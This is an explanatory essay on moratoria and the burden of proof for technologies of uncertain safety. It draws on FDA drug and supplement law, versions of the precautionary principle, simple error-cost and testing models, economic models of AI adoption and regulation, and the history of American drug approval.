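# Moratoria and the burden of proof for technologies of uncertain safety

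## Two default rules and what a moratorium is

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity. Governments, research funders and groups of scientists have called moratoria on technologies whose safety nobody could yet judge, such as recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and police facial recognition. Some lawmakers now want one on the development of the most capable AI systems. A moratorium interrupts the default rule, which determines what people may do with a new technology while the evidence on its safety is missing or disputed. Lawmakers mostly choose between two default rules, one that lets a firm sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm and one that requires the firm to show that the product is safe before selling it.

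### One capsule, two rules

American law applies both rules to products that people swallow, and the maker's own label can decide which one governs. Suppose a company makes capsules of a herbal extract. Shops have sold the herb since the 1980s, but nobody has run a clinical trial of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both drugs and dietary supplements. According to its *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, the capsule is a drug if the maker offers it as a treatment for a disease, but a dietary supplement if the maker offers it to supplement the diet and makes no claim about any disease.

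Under the U.S. Code (2020), the compilation of federal statutes, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect, and the application must include full reports of the studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application) lists the grounds on which the FDA may turn an application down. One is that tests show the drug to be unsafe. Another is "insufficient information about the drug to determine whether the product is safe", so the FDA may refuse an application that contains no studies without finding that the drug is unsafe. A drug whose maker never runs a trial therefore cannot lawfully go on sale.

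Congress has given the FDA no power to approve dietary supplements before they are sold. A supplement's maker is legally responsible for its safety but generally does not have to show the agency its evidence, before or after the launch, and the FDA often does not know that a new product exists. To get a supplement off the shelves as unsafe, the government must ordinarily show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people take it as the label suggests. The food chapter of the U.S. Code puts the burden of proof on the United States for every element of that case and requires the court to decide the matter afresh instead of deferring to the agency. If no evidence ever emerges, the supplement stays on sale.

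Under the first arrangement, an approval regime, a firm may not sell or use a product until a regulator accepts evidence of its safety. Under the second, a permit-until-harm regime, a firm may sell or use the product until the state or an injured person shows harm. The capsule is chemically identical in both stories, and people know equally little about it.

### Who loses when the evidence runs out

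The term "burden of proof" has long caused lawyers trouble because they have used it for two different burdens. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence is evenly balanced after everyone has presented theirs.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced, as *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows. The parents of Brian Schaffer, who had learning disabilities, argued that their school district's plan for his education was inadequate. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district, and the administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents,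 and they lost.

The justices relied on the law's usual rule that whoever asks a court to change the present state of affairs bears the risk of failing to prove the case. Congress had written a similar rule for federal agencies in 1946, placing the burden of proof on the "proponent of a rule or order" unless a statute provides otherwise. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court used that provision to strike down a Department of Labor practice of letting claimants for disability and death benefits win when the evidence on each side was equally strong. One of the claimants was a miner with 31 years in the coal industry, and the evidence on whether he had black lung disease was evenly balanced.

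Ordinary legal practice tends to place the burden of proof on whichever side wants to change the existing rule, which gives legislators more influence over uncertain technologies than they may notice. The burden usually falls on the maker if the law starts with the market closed, and on the regulator if it starts with the market open.

The Court also remarked in *Schaffer* that very few cases end in a true tie. That is probably right for lawsuits in which both parties have records and expert witnesses. With new technologies, often no one has done the study that would break the tie, so ties are more common and the burden of proof decides a larger share of the outcomes.

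The parents in *Schaffer* also made an argument that comes up constantly in disputes over technology, that it was unfair to make them prove facts their opponent knew best. The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it because Congress had addressed the imbalance by letting parents inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation, in some circumstances at public expense. Makers of new products usually know more about them than anyone else. Legislators can respond by putting the burden of proof on the maker. They can also leave it on the public and force the maker to open its files, but then someone on the public side must have the skill to read them.

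The two duties can fall on different parties. A supplement maker who uses an ingredient that was not on the US market before 15 October 1994 must generally send the FDA its safety information at least 75 days before launch, with an exception for some substances already in the food supply. The maker therefore has to produce evidence, but if the FDA thinks that evidence is inadequate and goes to court, the government must prove that it is. In arguments about new technology, "burden of proof" usually covers both who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing or unconvincing.

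The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, sets how strong the evidence must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil courts ask only which account is more likely. American law requires "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The standard can undo much of the effect of assigning the burden to one party. A maker who bears the burden but can meet it with a signed assurance faces very light scrutiny before approval, and a regulator who bears it but needs only a reasonable suspicion can quickly take products off the market.

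### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle does not shift the burden of proof onto makers, though people who want to shift it often appeal to the principle. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) calls on states to take a precautionary approach to the environment "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

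With those qualifications, the principle applies only to states protecting the environment, only when the possible damage is grave, and only to measures worth their cost. It removes unfinished science as an excuse for inaction. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much, and the principle doesn't settle who must produce the evidence or who loses if there is none. A country with a permit-until-harm regime can comply by acting early, on partial evidence.

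The stronger version came from a private meeting. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy organisation, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators to Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters. Their consensus statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causes and effects "are not fully established scientifically". They also wrote that the burden of proof should fall on "the proponent of an activity" and not on the public.

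The Wingspread participants dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, and they did not require measures to be cost-effective. They addressed companies, communities and individuals as well as governments, and wanted precaution in "all human endeavors". They also called for an examination of every alternative, including doing nothing. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what caused their injuries. But they set no standard of proof and did not say how much evidence it takes to "raise" a threat. If any suspicion were enough, and the proponent then had to prove complete harmlessness, few activities could go ahead.

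John Hathcock, an official of a supplement industry association, called proof of safety for new foods an "impossible demand" in *The Precautionary Principle* (Hathcock 2000). He is right that absolute safety cannot be proved, since no finite set of tests rules out every harm. That is a reason to reject an unreachable standard, but not to reject moving the burden of proof. Drug makers carry that burden and regularly meet it, because the law requires adequate tests by the methods reasonably available, for a stated use.

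Critics tend to attack the strictest version of the principle. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014), a defence of the permit-until-harm rule from a market-oriented research centre, describes the principle as a demand that developers prove their inventions "will not cause any harms", including harms to cultural norms and traditions. That goes further than either Rio or Wingspread. Thierer's own default is "innovation allowed", under which those who want restrictions must make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. This both shifts the burden of proof and sets a high standard for meeting it, and a reader could accept the shift without accepting the standard.

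European officials have taken a position between these. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats prior approval as one way of applying precaution, already in force for drugs, pesticides and food additives, where the legislator has deliberately reversed the burden of proof. For everything else, the Commission left reversal to case-by-case decisions instead of making it a general rule. It also rejected the aim of zero risk. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, European consumers must in most cases demonstrate the danger themselves. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, wanted more and listed reversal of the burden among the marks of a workable principle, as edie's *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle* reported. The disagreement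 continues, though EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, found that most experts do not think the principle calls for bans or a reversed burden.

Regulators also have options between approval and refusal. In *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the OECD imagines a regulator who must rule on the first steam engine with modern knowledge of global warming. Refusal would forgo industrialisation, and unconditional approval would ignore the climate. The OECD suggests permission with periodic reviews of the effects, or small pilots that expand as knowledge grows. These schemes still need a default rule for when a review is inconclusive.

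### Moratorium and ban

A moratorium is a halt presented as temporary. It can take the form of a law, a refusal of funding, or an agreement among the people who do the work. A ban is a prohibition with no promised end. A moratorium can still outlast a ban, because legislators can renew a moratorium for decades or repeal a ban within a year.

Moratoria also differ from approval regimes, although both keep products off the market. Under an approval regime, each maker can sell its product once it proves that product safe. A moratorium usually covers a whole class of products or experiments and ends for all of them at once, so a careful developer with good evidence may wait as long as a careless one. Some moratoria end when a lifting condition (a specified finding, event or vote) is met. Others have an expiry date and end then unless someone renews them.

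Suppose a legislature halts sales of all extracts like the one in the capsule for two years, and nobody does any research in that time. If the law contains only an expiry date, sales resume in the third year even though nobody knows more about the extracts' safety, and anyone who wants the halt to continue must win a new vote. If the halt ends only when an agency finds the extracts safe, they stay off sale until the makers or someone else pays for studies. The clause on how a moratorium ends therefore assigns the burden of proof, whether or not its drafters saw it that way.

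International trade law offers a third design, which requires the government to look for the missing evidence. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may restrict a product provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must base the restriction on the pertinent information available. It must then seek more information and review the restriction within a reasonable period, which the organisation's appeal judges determine case by case. The European Commission interprets "provisional" as depending on scientific progress rather than a time limit, and adds that tight budgets or political priorities should not excuse long delays.

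### The parts of a regime, and four ways it can turn out

Two regimes with the same burden and standard of proof can still work very differently, because they can differ in what they cover, who enforces them and how they end.

A restriction can cover sale, use, funding or research. Drug law restricts sale but lets firms run supervised trials, so a maker can gather the evidence that approval requires. A halt on research may prevent the findings that would justify lifting it. A funding halt affects only people who depend on that funder, and a ban on police use of facial recognition doesn't apply to private buyers. A new requirement may also cover products already on the market. Exempting them is called grandfathering. For example, the herb in the capsule is exempt from the 75-day notice for supplement ingredients because shops were already selling it before October 1994.

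Enforcement is easier under an approval regime, since an inspector who finds an unapproved drug on sale needs to prove little more than the missing approval. Under a permit-until-harm regime, the enforcer must gather evidence about the substance itself. The FDA, for example, does not test supplements before sale and has limited resources to analyse them afterwards, so it relies on inspections and on reports of illness from companies, doctors and customers. A voluntary pause may have no enforcers except the participants' colleagues and funders.

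A rule is lifted when someone with the authority to end it does so, whether or not the evidence has improved. It has lapsed when it reaches its expiry date and nobody renews it. It is lasting if it still binds the people it was meant to bind.

The remaining outcome, evaded, is harder to spot because the rule is still in force while people avoid it, and they may do so lawfully. A maker who cannot get the capsule approved as an arthritis drug can remove the word "arthritis" from the label and sell it as a supplement. Congress has narrowed this route. An ingredient generally cannot become a supplement once the FDA has approved it as a drug, or once it is in substantial and publicly known clinical trials under FDA authorisation. The exception is an ingredient that was sold as a food or supplement before then, as the old herb in the capsule was.

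## How the default rule changes the likely errors

A regulator ruling on a technology of uncertain safety can approve one that is harmful (a false approval) or refuse one that is safe and useful (a false refusal). When evidence is missing, a rule that permits a technology until harm is shown tends to produce false approvals, and a rule that requires approval first tends to produce false refusals. Which default is better depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it does.

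### The break-even probability

Suppose a technology is harmful with probability p. Society loses H if it deploys a harmful technology, and forgoes a benefit of B if it withholds a safe one. Deployment brings B with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p, while withholding brings neither. On average, deployment is worthwhile if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which rearranges to:

p < B/(B + H)

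If a safe technology yields a benefit (B) of 1 and a harmful one causes a loss (H) of 99, deployment breaks even when the probability of harm is 1%. At a 2% probability of harm, the technology is 98% likely to be safe, but deploying it loses 1 on average (an expected gain of 0.98 minus an expected loss of 1.98).

When the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 50%. That is roughly the standard of proof in most civil courts, where wrongly ruling for one side is about as bad as wrongly ruling for the other. A legislature that uses the same standard for a technology with B = 1 and H = 99 tolerates a probability of harm of up to 50%, fifty times the 1% that the formula gives.

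People seldom agree on these numbers for a new technology, but the formula helps show where they disagree. Two officials may both put the chance of harm at 2% and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the harm would be 99 times the benefit, which makes the break-even probability 1%, and the other thinks it would be 20 times, which makes it almost 5%. A default rule is a general guess about whether unstudied technologies fall above or below the break-even probability.

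### What a test changes

A regulator can usually ask for a test, but tests are sometimes wrong. In an example with 10,000 technologies, 500 are harmful, so p is 5% before testing. Of the harmful technologies, 80% fail the test, and 90% of the safe ones pass. The stakes are still 1 and 99.

After one round, 100 harmful technologies and 8,550 safe ones have passed, so about 1.2% of those that passed are harmful. That is still above the break-even probability, so a regulator should turn down a technology that has passed its only test. If the regulator requires two passes, and the two tests make their mistakes independently, 20 harmful and 7,695 safe technologies get through, and the chance of harm falls to about 0.3%.

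Now suppose that the technologies are already in use and an enforcer must show that one is more likely than not to be harmful. One failed test is not enough. Safe technologies are so much more common that 950 of them fail along with 400 harmful ones, so the chance of harm after a failure is only 30%. A second failure raises the chance to 77%, which meets the enforcer's burden of proof. But the same pair of tests leaves 180 harmful technologies in use because they do not fail both.

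| Rule | Harmful technologies in use | Safe technologies kept out | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 500 | 0 | 49,500 |
| Permit unless two tests fail | 180 | 95 | 17,915 |
| Approve after one pass | 100 | 950 | 10,850 |
| Approve after two passes | 20 | 1,805 | 3,785 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

With these numbers, approving technologies after a single pass does worse than refusing everything. Requiring a third pass lowers the total loss to about 2,970, but requiring a fourth raises it to about 3,350, because the regulator then rejects thousands of safe technologies to catch the last few harmful ones.

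The right standard also depends on how likely a product is to be harmful before testing. If half of the 10,000 were harmful, a product that passed three tests would still have a 1.1% chance of being harmful, and the regulator would need a fourth test. If only one in 200 were harmful, permitting them all untested would be better than refusing them all. A single standard will therefore be too lax for some classes of product and too strict for others.

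This assumes that the tests fail independently. If the second test has the same blind spot as the first, it adds little, because it will miss the same harmful technologies. Agencies that set error rates in advance, as drug regulators do for trials, still have to ask whether two trials could be wrong for the same reason.

### How much a clean record proves

Often the evidence for safety is simply that nothing has gone wrong so far. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To derive this, let r be the true failure rate, so that the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

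At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If 10 million people then use the product, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The confidence level is a standard of proof, and a regulator who insists on 99% needs about one and a half times as many trials.

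The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A one-year study of a substance that causes disease after 20 years will not detect the disease, however many people take part. The rule also concerns the failure rate per use, so it does not apply to a harm that could happen only once, such as the escape of a new pathogen that then spreads by itself.

### Waiting to learn, or using to learn

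The break-even formula assumes that the regulator must decide now or never. A regulator who can wait should sometimes do so even when deployment looks worthwhile, if deployment would be irreversible.

With the same stakes and a chance of harm below 1%, say 0.8%, immediate deployment is worth 0.20 on average. If a year's study would settle whether the technology is harmful, and a year's delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.89, because society collects 90% of the benefit if the technology is safe and suffers no harm if it is not. The difference of 0.69 is the option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until the evidence arrives.

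Either of two changes to the example reverses the answer. If the study yields no information, waiting reduces the expected value from 0.20 to 0.18, so a halt without research is a loss. If society could withdraw the technology after a year, having suffered only a tenth of the harm, immediate deployment would be worth 0.91, slightly more than waiting.

Both calculations assume that the study can proceed while the technology stays off the market, but some harms appear only when people use a technology at scale. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that case over two periods. The more widely society adopts the technology in the first period, the more likely it is to notice any harm before the second. The technology brings a benefit b whether or not it is harmful, and if it is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger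 than b. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below b/d, which is the break-even formula with b = B and d = B + H.

If society can reverse adoption, learning from use raises that limit. When the probability is above b/d, full adoption in the first period causes a net loss on average, but it also reveals whether to continue. With a discount factor of δ on the second period, the limit becomes (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The manuscript's formal statement has a minus sign in the denominator, but its derivation gives a plus.) With b = 1, d = 100 and δ = 0.9, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If the probability is between those two figures, an approval regime that required evidence before any use would keep the technology out forever, because only use could produce the evidence.

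When adoption is irreversible, partial adoption is best. With the same numbers, the payoff in Gans's model is highest when society adopts the technology a little over halfway at a 0.9% chance of harm and a little under halfway at 1.1%. If society could not learn about the risk, the best level would drop from full adoption to none at 1%. Limited deployment makes sense for optimists, who want to avoid being locked into a harmful technology, and for mild pessimists, who want to find out whether it is harmful.

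Gans thinks that testing before sale works well for drugs and physical products, whose behaviour changes little between the laboratory and the market. It works less well where people adapt to the technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may be heading for a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, but if one comes, some sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the new technology's capability.

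In this model, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an expected wait of 20 years if one is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

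When the possible damages are large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement makes the possible disaster worse, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

These timetables illustrate the model and are poor forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, which would strengthen the case for small experiments. Much of the disagreement with Gans is therefore about whether people can discover a given harm without widespread use, which varies by harm. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives instructions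 for making a poison, but it can't easily test what years of chatbot use do to schools.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about every sector to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder rule that lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely and bars high-damage sectors until a set date, and they prove that some version of this rule always does better than no regulation. The rule amounts to a moratorium on the riskiest uses. Its expiry date makes sense because, in the model, evidence accumulates over time even if nobody uses the technology.

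### Who pays for the evidence

So far the evidence has arrived by itself or through a test that somebody paid for. The default rule affects whether anybody pays.

A hypothetical firm expects a $10 million profit from a new product. The product has a 5% chance of being harmful, and a $500,000 study would reveal whether it is. Under an approval regime, the firm earns nothing without the study and $9 million on average with it, so it pays for the study. Under a permit-until-harm regime, it earns $10 million if it skips the study and nobody else finds the harm, and $9 million on average if it does the study. Half of the difference is the cost of the study, and the other half is the 5% chance of losing the $10 million profit. Even a free study would leave the firm worse off on average, so the law gives its managers an incentive not to know whether the product is harmful. Chemicals law has long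 had to deal with the resulting gaps in data.

Liability can change that calculation. If the harm would be $300 million and the firm had to pay all of it, selling without a study would carry an expected liability of $15 million, so the firm would want the study. But if the firm has only $15 million to lose, its expected liability is $750,000, and skipping the study is again more profitable, at $9.25 million against $9 million. The expected liability falls further if injured people cannot prove what made them ill.

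In the model from *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), making developers pay for harm after it occurs brings their incentives closer to the public interest but cannot fully align them. Limited liability caps what a developer can lose, and a regulator may learn about the harm only in the far future, so the threat of a penalty has little effect on present decisions. The case for some control before deployment is therefore stronger where the possible harm far exceeds what the firm could pay, and weaker where harms are small, quick to appear and easy to trace.

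An approval regime can instead leave useful products untested. If the expected profit is only $400,000, the firm will not spend $500,000 on a study, and the product stays off the market. The herbal extract in the capsule is probably in this position, because rival firms could sell the same herb without paying for a trial. A public body can fund the study instead, so that the firm does not have to pay for the evidence, though it still cannot sell the product without it.

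According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener supports putting the burden of proof on makers because they are best placed to produce the evidence, but he warns that doing so can lead to overregulation.

### Limits for a firm that knows more than its regulator

A developer usually learns about its technology before the regulator does, and it may have no reason to report what it learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* examines what a regulator should do when it doesn't know how the developer learns. In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer finds out more as it proceeds. Development is irreversible, and the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator looks for the policy whose worst possible result is least bad, whatever the developer learns.

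The best policy of this sort combines an up-front fee with a hard quota on development. Within the quota, the developer pays nothing extra for each further step. A charge on each step could lead it to stop just to avoid paying. Without that charge, it stops only if it has learned something bad enough that the public would want it to stop too.

The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a firm is willing to continue as long as the chance of harm is below 10%, while the public would want it to stop at anything above 1%. Several months without an accident might lower the firm's estimate to 5%, so it continues in good faith when the public would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a quota the losses from this kind of learning can grow without limit, and that a tax proportional to development may not prevent them. Such learning is plausible for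 rare, extreme harms such as pandemics, because a long quiet period is expected both before a rare disaster and in a safe world.

The quota also stops firms whose optimism is well founded, because the regulator can't distinguish them from firms that are too optimistic. A regulator that learns for itself can adjust the quota as its beliefs change. How well a worst-case policy works therefore depends on the agency's expertise, and an agency that never learns will keep making false refusals.

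*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a later model that includes both learning by use and learning by waiting. In the model, scaling up a technology reveals its effects but is irreversible. Waiting also provides information, but it postpones the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

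The policy with the best worst-case outcome is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer may have scaled the technology by each date, based on what the regulator has learned by then. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were scaling the technology itself with its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever else the developer knows, the public does at least as well under this limit as it would if the regulator were in direct control. A developer that goes slower than the cap does so to keep open the chance of stopping later, and the public also benefits from that caution.

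They also prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters because a developer who expects the regulator to abandon a rule may plan around it.

The model has one developer and one regulator, who can see how far the technology has gone and enforce the cap, and it has no foreign competitor outside the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be, who should set them or how anyone would monitor them. They also argue that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. The learning from scaling fits their model well, but the lack of harm is a weaker reason, since their own earlier paper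 explains why an absence of disasters can make people too confident.

### When every option carries a risk

Sunstein defines strong precaution as a rule that requires governments to regulate any activity that might endanger people or nature, however weak the evidence and however expensive the controls. The best-known objection to this rule, which Sunstein raised, is that it gives no guidance because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

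Sunstein's examples all involve harms that regulation itself can cause. Long testing before sale protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives some patients of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal, which kills people through air pollution and adds to global warming. Substitutes for asbestos can also cause cancer. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but keeping them out might leave people hungry. Sunstein suggests that the strong precautionary principle appears to work only because people notice the risks of a new technology and overlook the risks of going without it.

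The objection succeeds against a rule that counts only one kind of error. Sunstein quotes congressional testimony from the president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, calling for a halt to risky activities until scientific evidence "shows that the damage will not occur". This standard sets the acceptable probability of harm at zero, but 3/n stays above zero however large n is. The objection does not apply to the break-even rule, because B includes the harm done by refusal. If a new drug would save lives, so that the loss from withholding a safe one is 20 instead of 1, the break-even probability in the earlier example rises from 1% to about 17%.

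Sunstein, too, thinks the effect of shifting the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. He accepts weak precaution, including the Rio wording, and calls it a truism useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will act.

The usual reply to the objection, which Sunstein has himself developed, confines strong precaution to catastrophic or irreversible harms. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He also favours special precautions against the worst case where a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the first idea as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. This narrower principle gives guidance because it compares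 the two errors, such as the permanent loss of a species and a year's delay that is usually recoverable.

The reply is weaker when both choices could cause irreversible harm, as with nuclear power. A reactor accident can make land uninhabitable for generations, but burning coal instead warms the climate for even longer. Neither choice preserves the status quo, so a regulator still has to estimate the size and probability of both harms.

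## Proof before sale: drug approval

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. Congress moved the burden of proof to the maker in two steps, each after a drug disaster. The approval system is now old enough that economists have been able to estimate the harm from both kinds of error, approving bad drugs and delaying or rejecting good ones.

### Two disasters and two laws

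In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but had not tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label read "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it did not.

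Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the maker of a new drug had to file evidence of its safety before sale. Unless the FDA objected, the application took effect automatically after 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency needed longer, so a slow or understaffed agency would let the drug through by default. According to the FDA's own history, regulators also had limited power to negotiate over which studies a company should do.

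Thalidomide nearly reached the American market this way. A West German company sold it as a sedative from 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60-day clock. She kept doing this until late 1961, when German doctors linked the drug to severe limb defects. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. Merrell had meanwhile given the tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which the 1938 act barely restricted.

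Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of October 1962, which ended silent consent by requiring the FDA to explicitly approve each new drug. They also gave the agency control over human trials and required makers to show "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and doubtful advertising claims since 1959. His bill originally addressed those issues, and it gained the votes to pass because of the thalidomide disaster.

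### From animal tests to the label

A company first tests a compound in cells and animals to find out which organs it damages and what dose is low enough to try in people. It then asks the FDA for permission to start human trials. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a hold. Approval by default, which the 1938 law applied to drug sales, therefore still exists at this stage, where few people take the drug and doctors watch them closely. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the participants must give informed consent.

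Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and look for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials enrol up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 trials enrol several hundred to several thousand, normally assigning them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

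The company then submits everything in a new drug application. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete and aims to finish a standard review of a new compound ten months later, or six months later for priority drugs. Its doctors, statisticians and chemists review the data, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. Because every drug has side effects, the reviewers judge safety by weighing risks against benefits, and they expect stronger proof of benefit from a riskier drug. The agency and the company agree on a label, and approval covers the uses, doses and warnings on it.

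Drugs need surveillance after sale because trials are too small to rule out rare side effects, as the 3/n rule implies. Makers must report serious reactions, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order new studies and label changes. Common harms can also take years to emerge. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

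In 2026 the FDA set out to shorten the wait before human trials. The agency proposed in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that drugmakers work with research institutions on their first applications and submit them in parts. It also clarified how much manufacturing data it needs at that stage, which it expects to save some companies 6 to 12 months. Wu (2026) reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that the agency formally announced the pilot in September.

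### Old drugs under the new standard

In 1938 Congress had exempted drugs already on sale, as long as their makers did not change the labels. In 1962, however, it required the FDA to review every drug the agency had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone and determine whether the drug worked.

The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to do the first assessment. According to the Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study*, the work began in April 1966 with 180 specialists in thirty panels. They used manufacturers' submissions, FDA files and the medical literature to judge each claim on each label separately, making tens of thousands of decisions. Two of the panels handled some 300 heart and circulation products, according to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*. The study's final report came out in 1969.

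Acting on the findings took far longer. The review covered more than 3,400 drugs and an even larger number of copies that had entered the market without approval, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. Makers contested many of the verdicts. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company that had no adequate and well-controlled studies, so makers could no longer keep a drug on the market simply by demanding a hearing. By 1984 the agency had classed 2,225 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 still pending.

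The review of old drugs is still unfinished after sixty years. On 27 May 2026 the FDA published its final decision on a group of pills combining oestrogen and androgen, whose docket dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain unresolved, including one on amphetamines. Congress put the burden of proof on the makers of old and new drugs alike, but the FDA lets the old drugs stay on sale while it decides. This largely explains the delay, because the maker of a new drug loses money for every month of review, whereas the maker of an old one earns money.

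### What the 1962 rule cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to weigh the new law's costs against its benefits, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account hostile to the agency, Peltzman built a statistical model of yearly drug introductions from the data for 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced afterwards without the amendments. The model predicted that the earlier rate of about 40 a year would continue, but the actual figure fell to about 16. Peltzman also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had dropped, and concluded that patients had lost much more from missing treatments than they had saved by avoiding useless ones.

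Introductions of new drugs did fall, but the cause is disputed. They had peaked in the late 1950s and were already declining when Congress acted. Thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more cautious, which would have slowed introductions even under the old law. A count of new drugs gives a breakthrough the same weight as another version of an existing antihistamine. Peltzman judged effectiveness partly by whether doctors kept prescribing a drug, but doctors often cannot tell whether a drug works without controlled trials.

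Comparison with Britain removes some of these problems. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. This suggests that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and that something common to both countries accounted for the rest of the increase.

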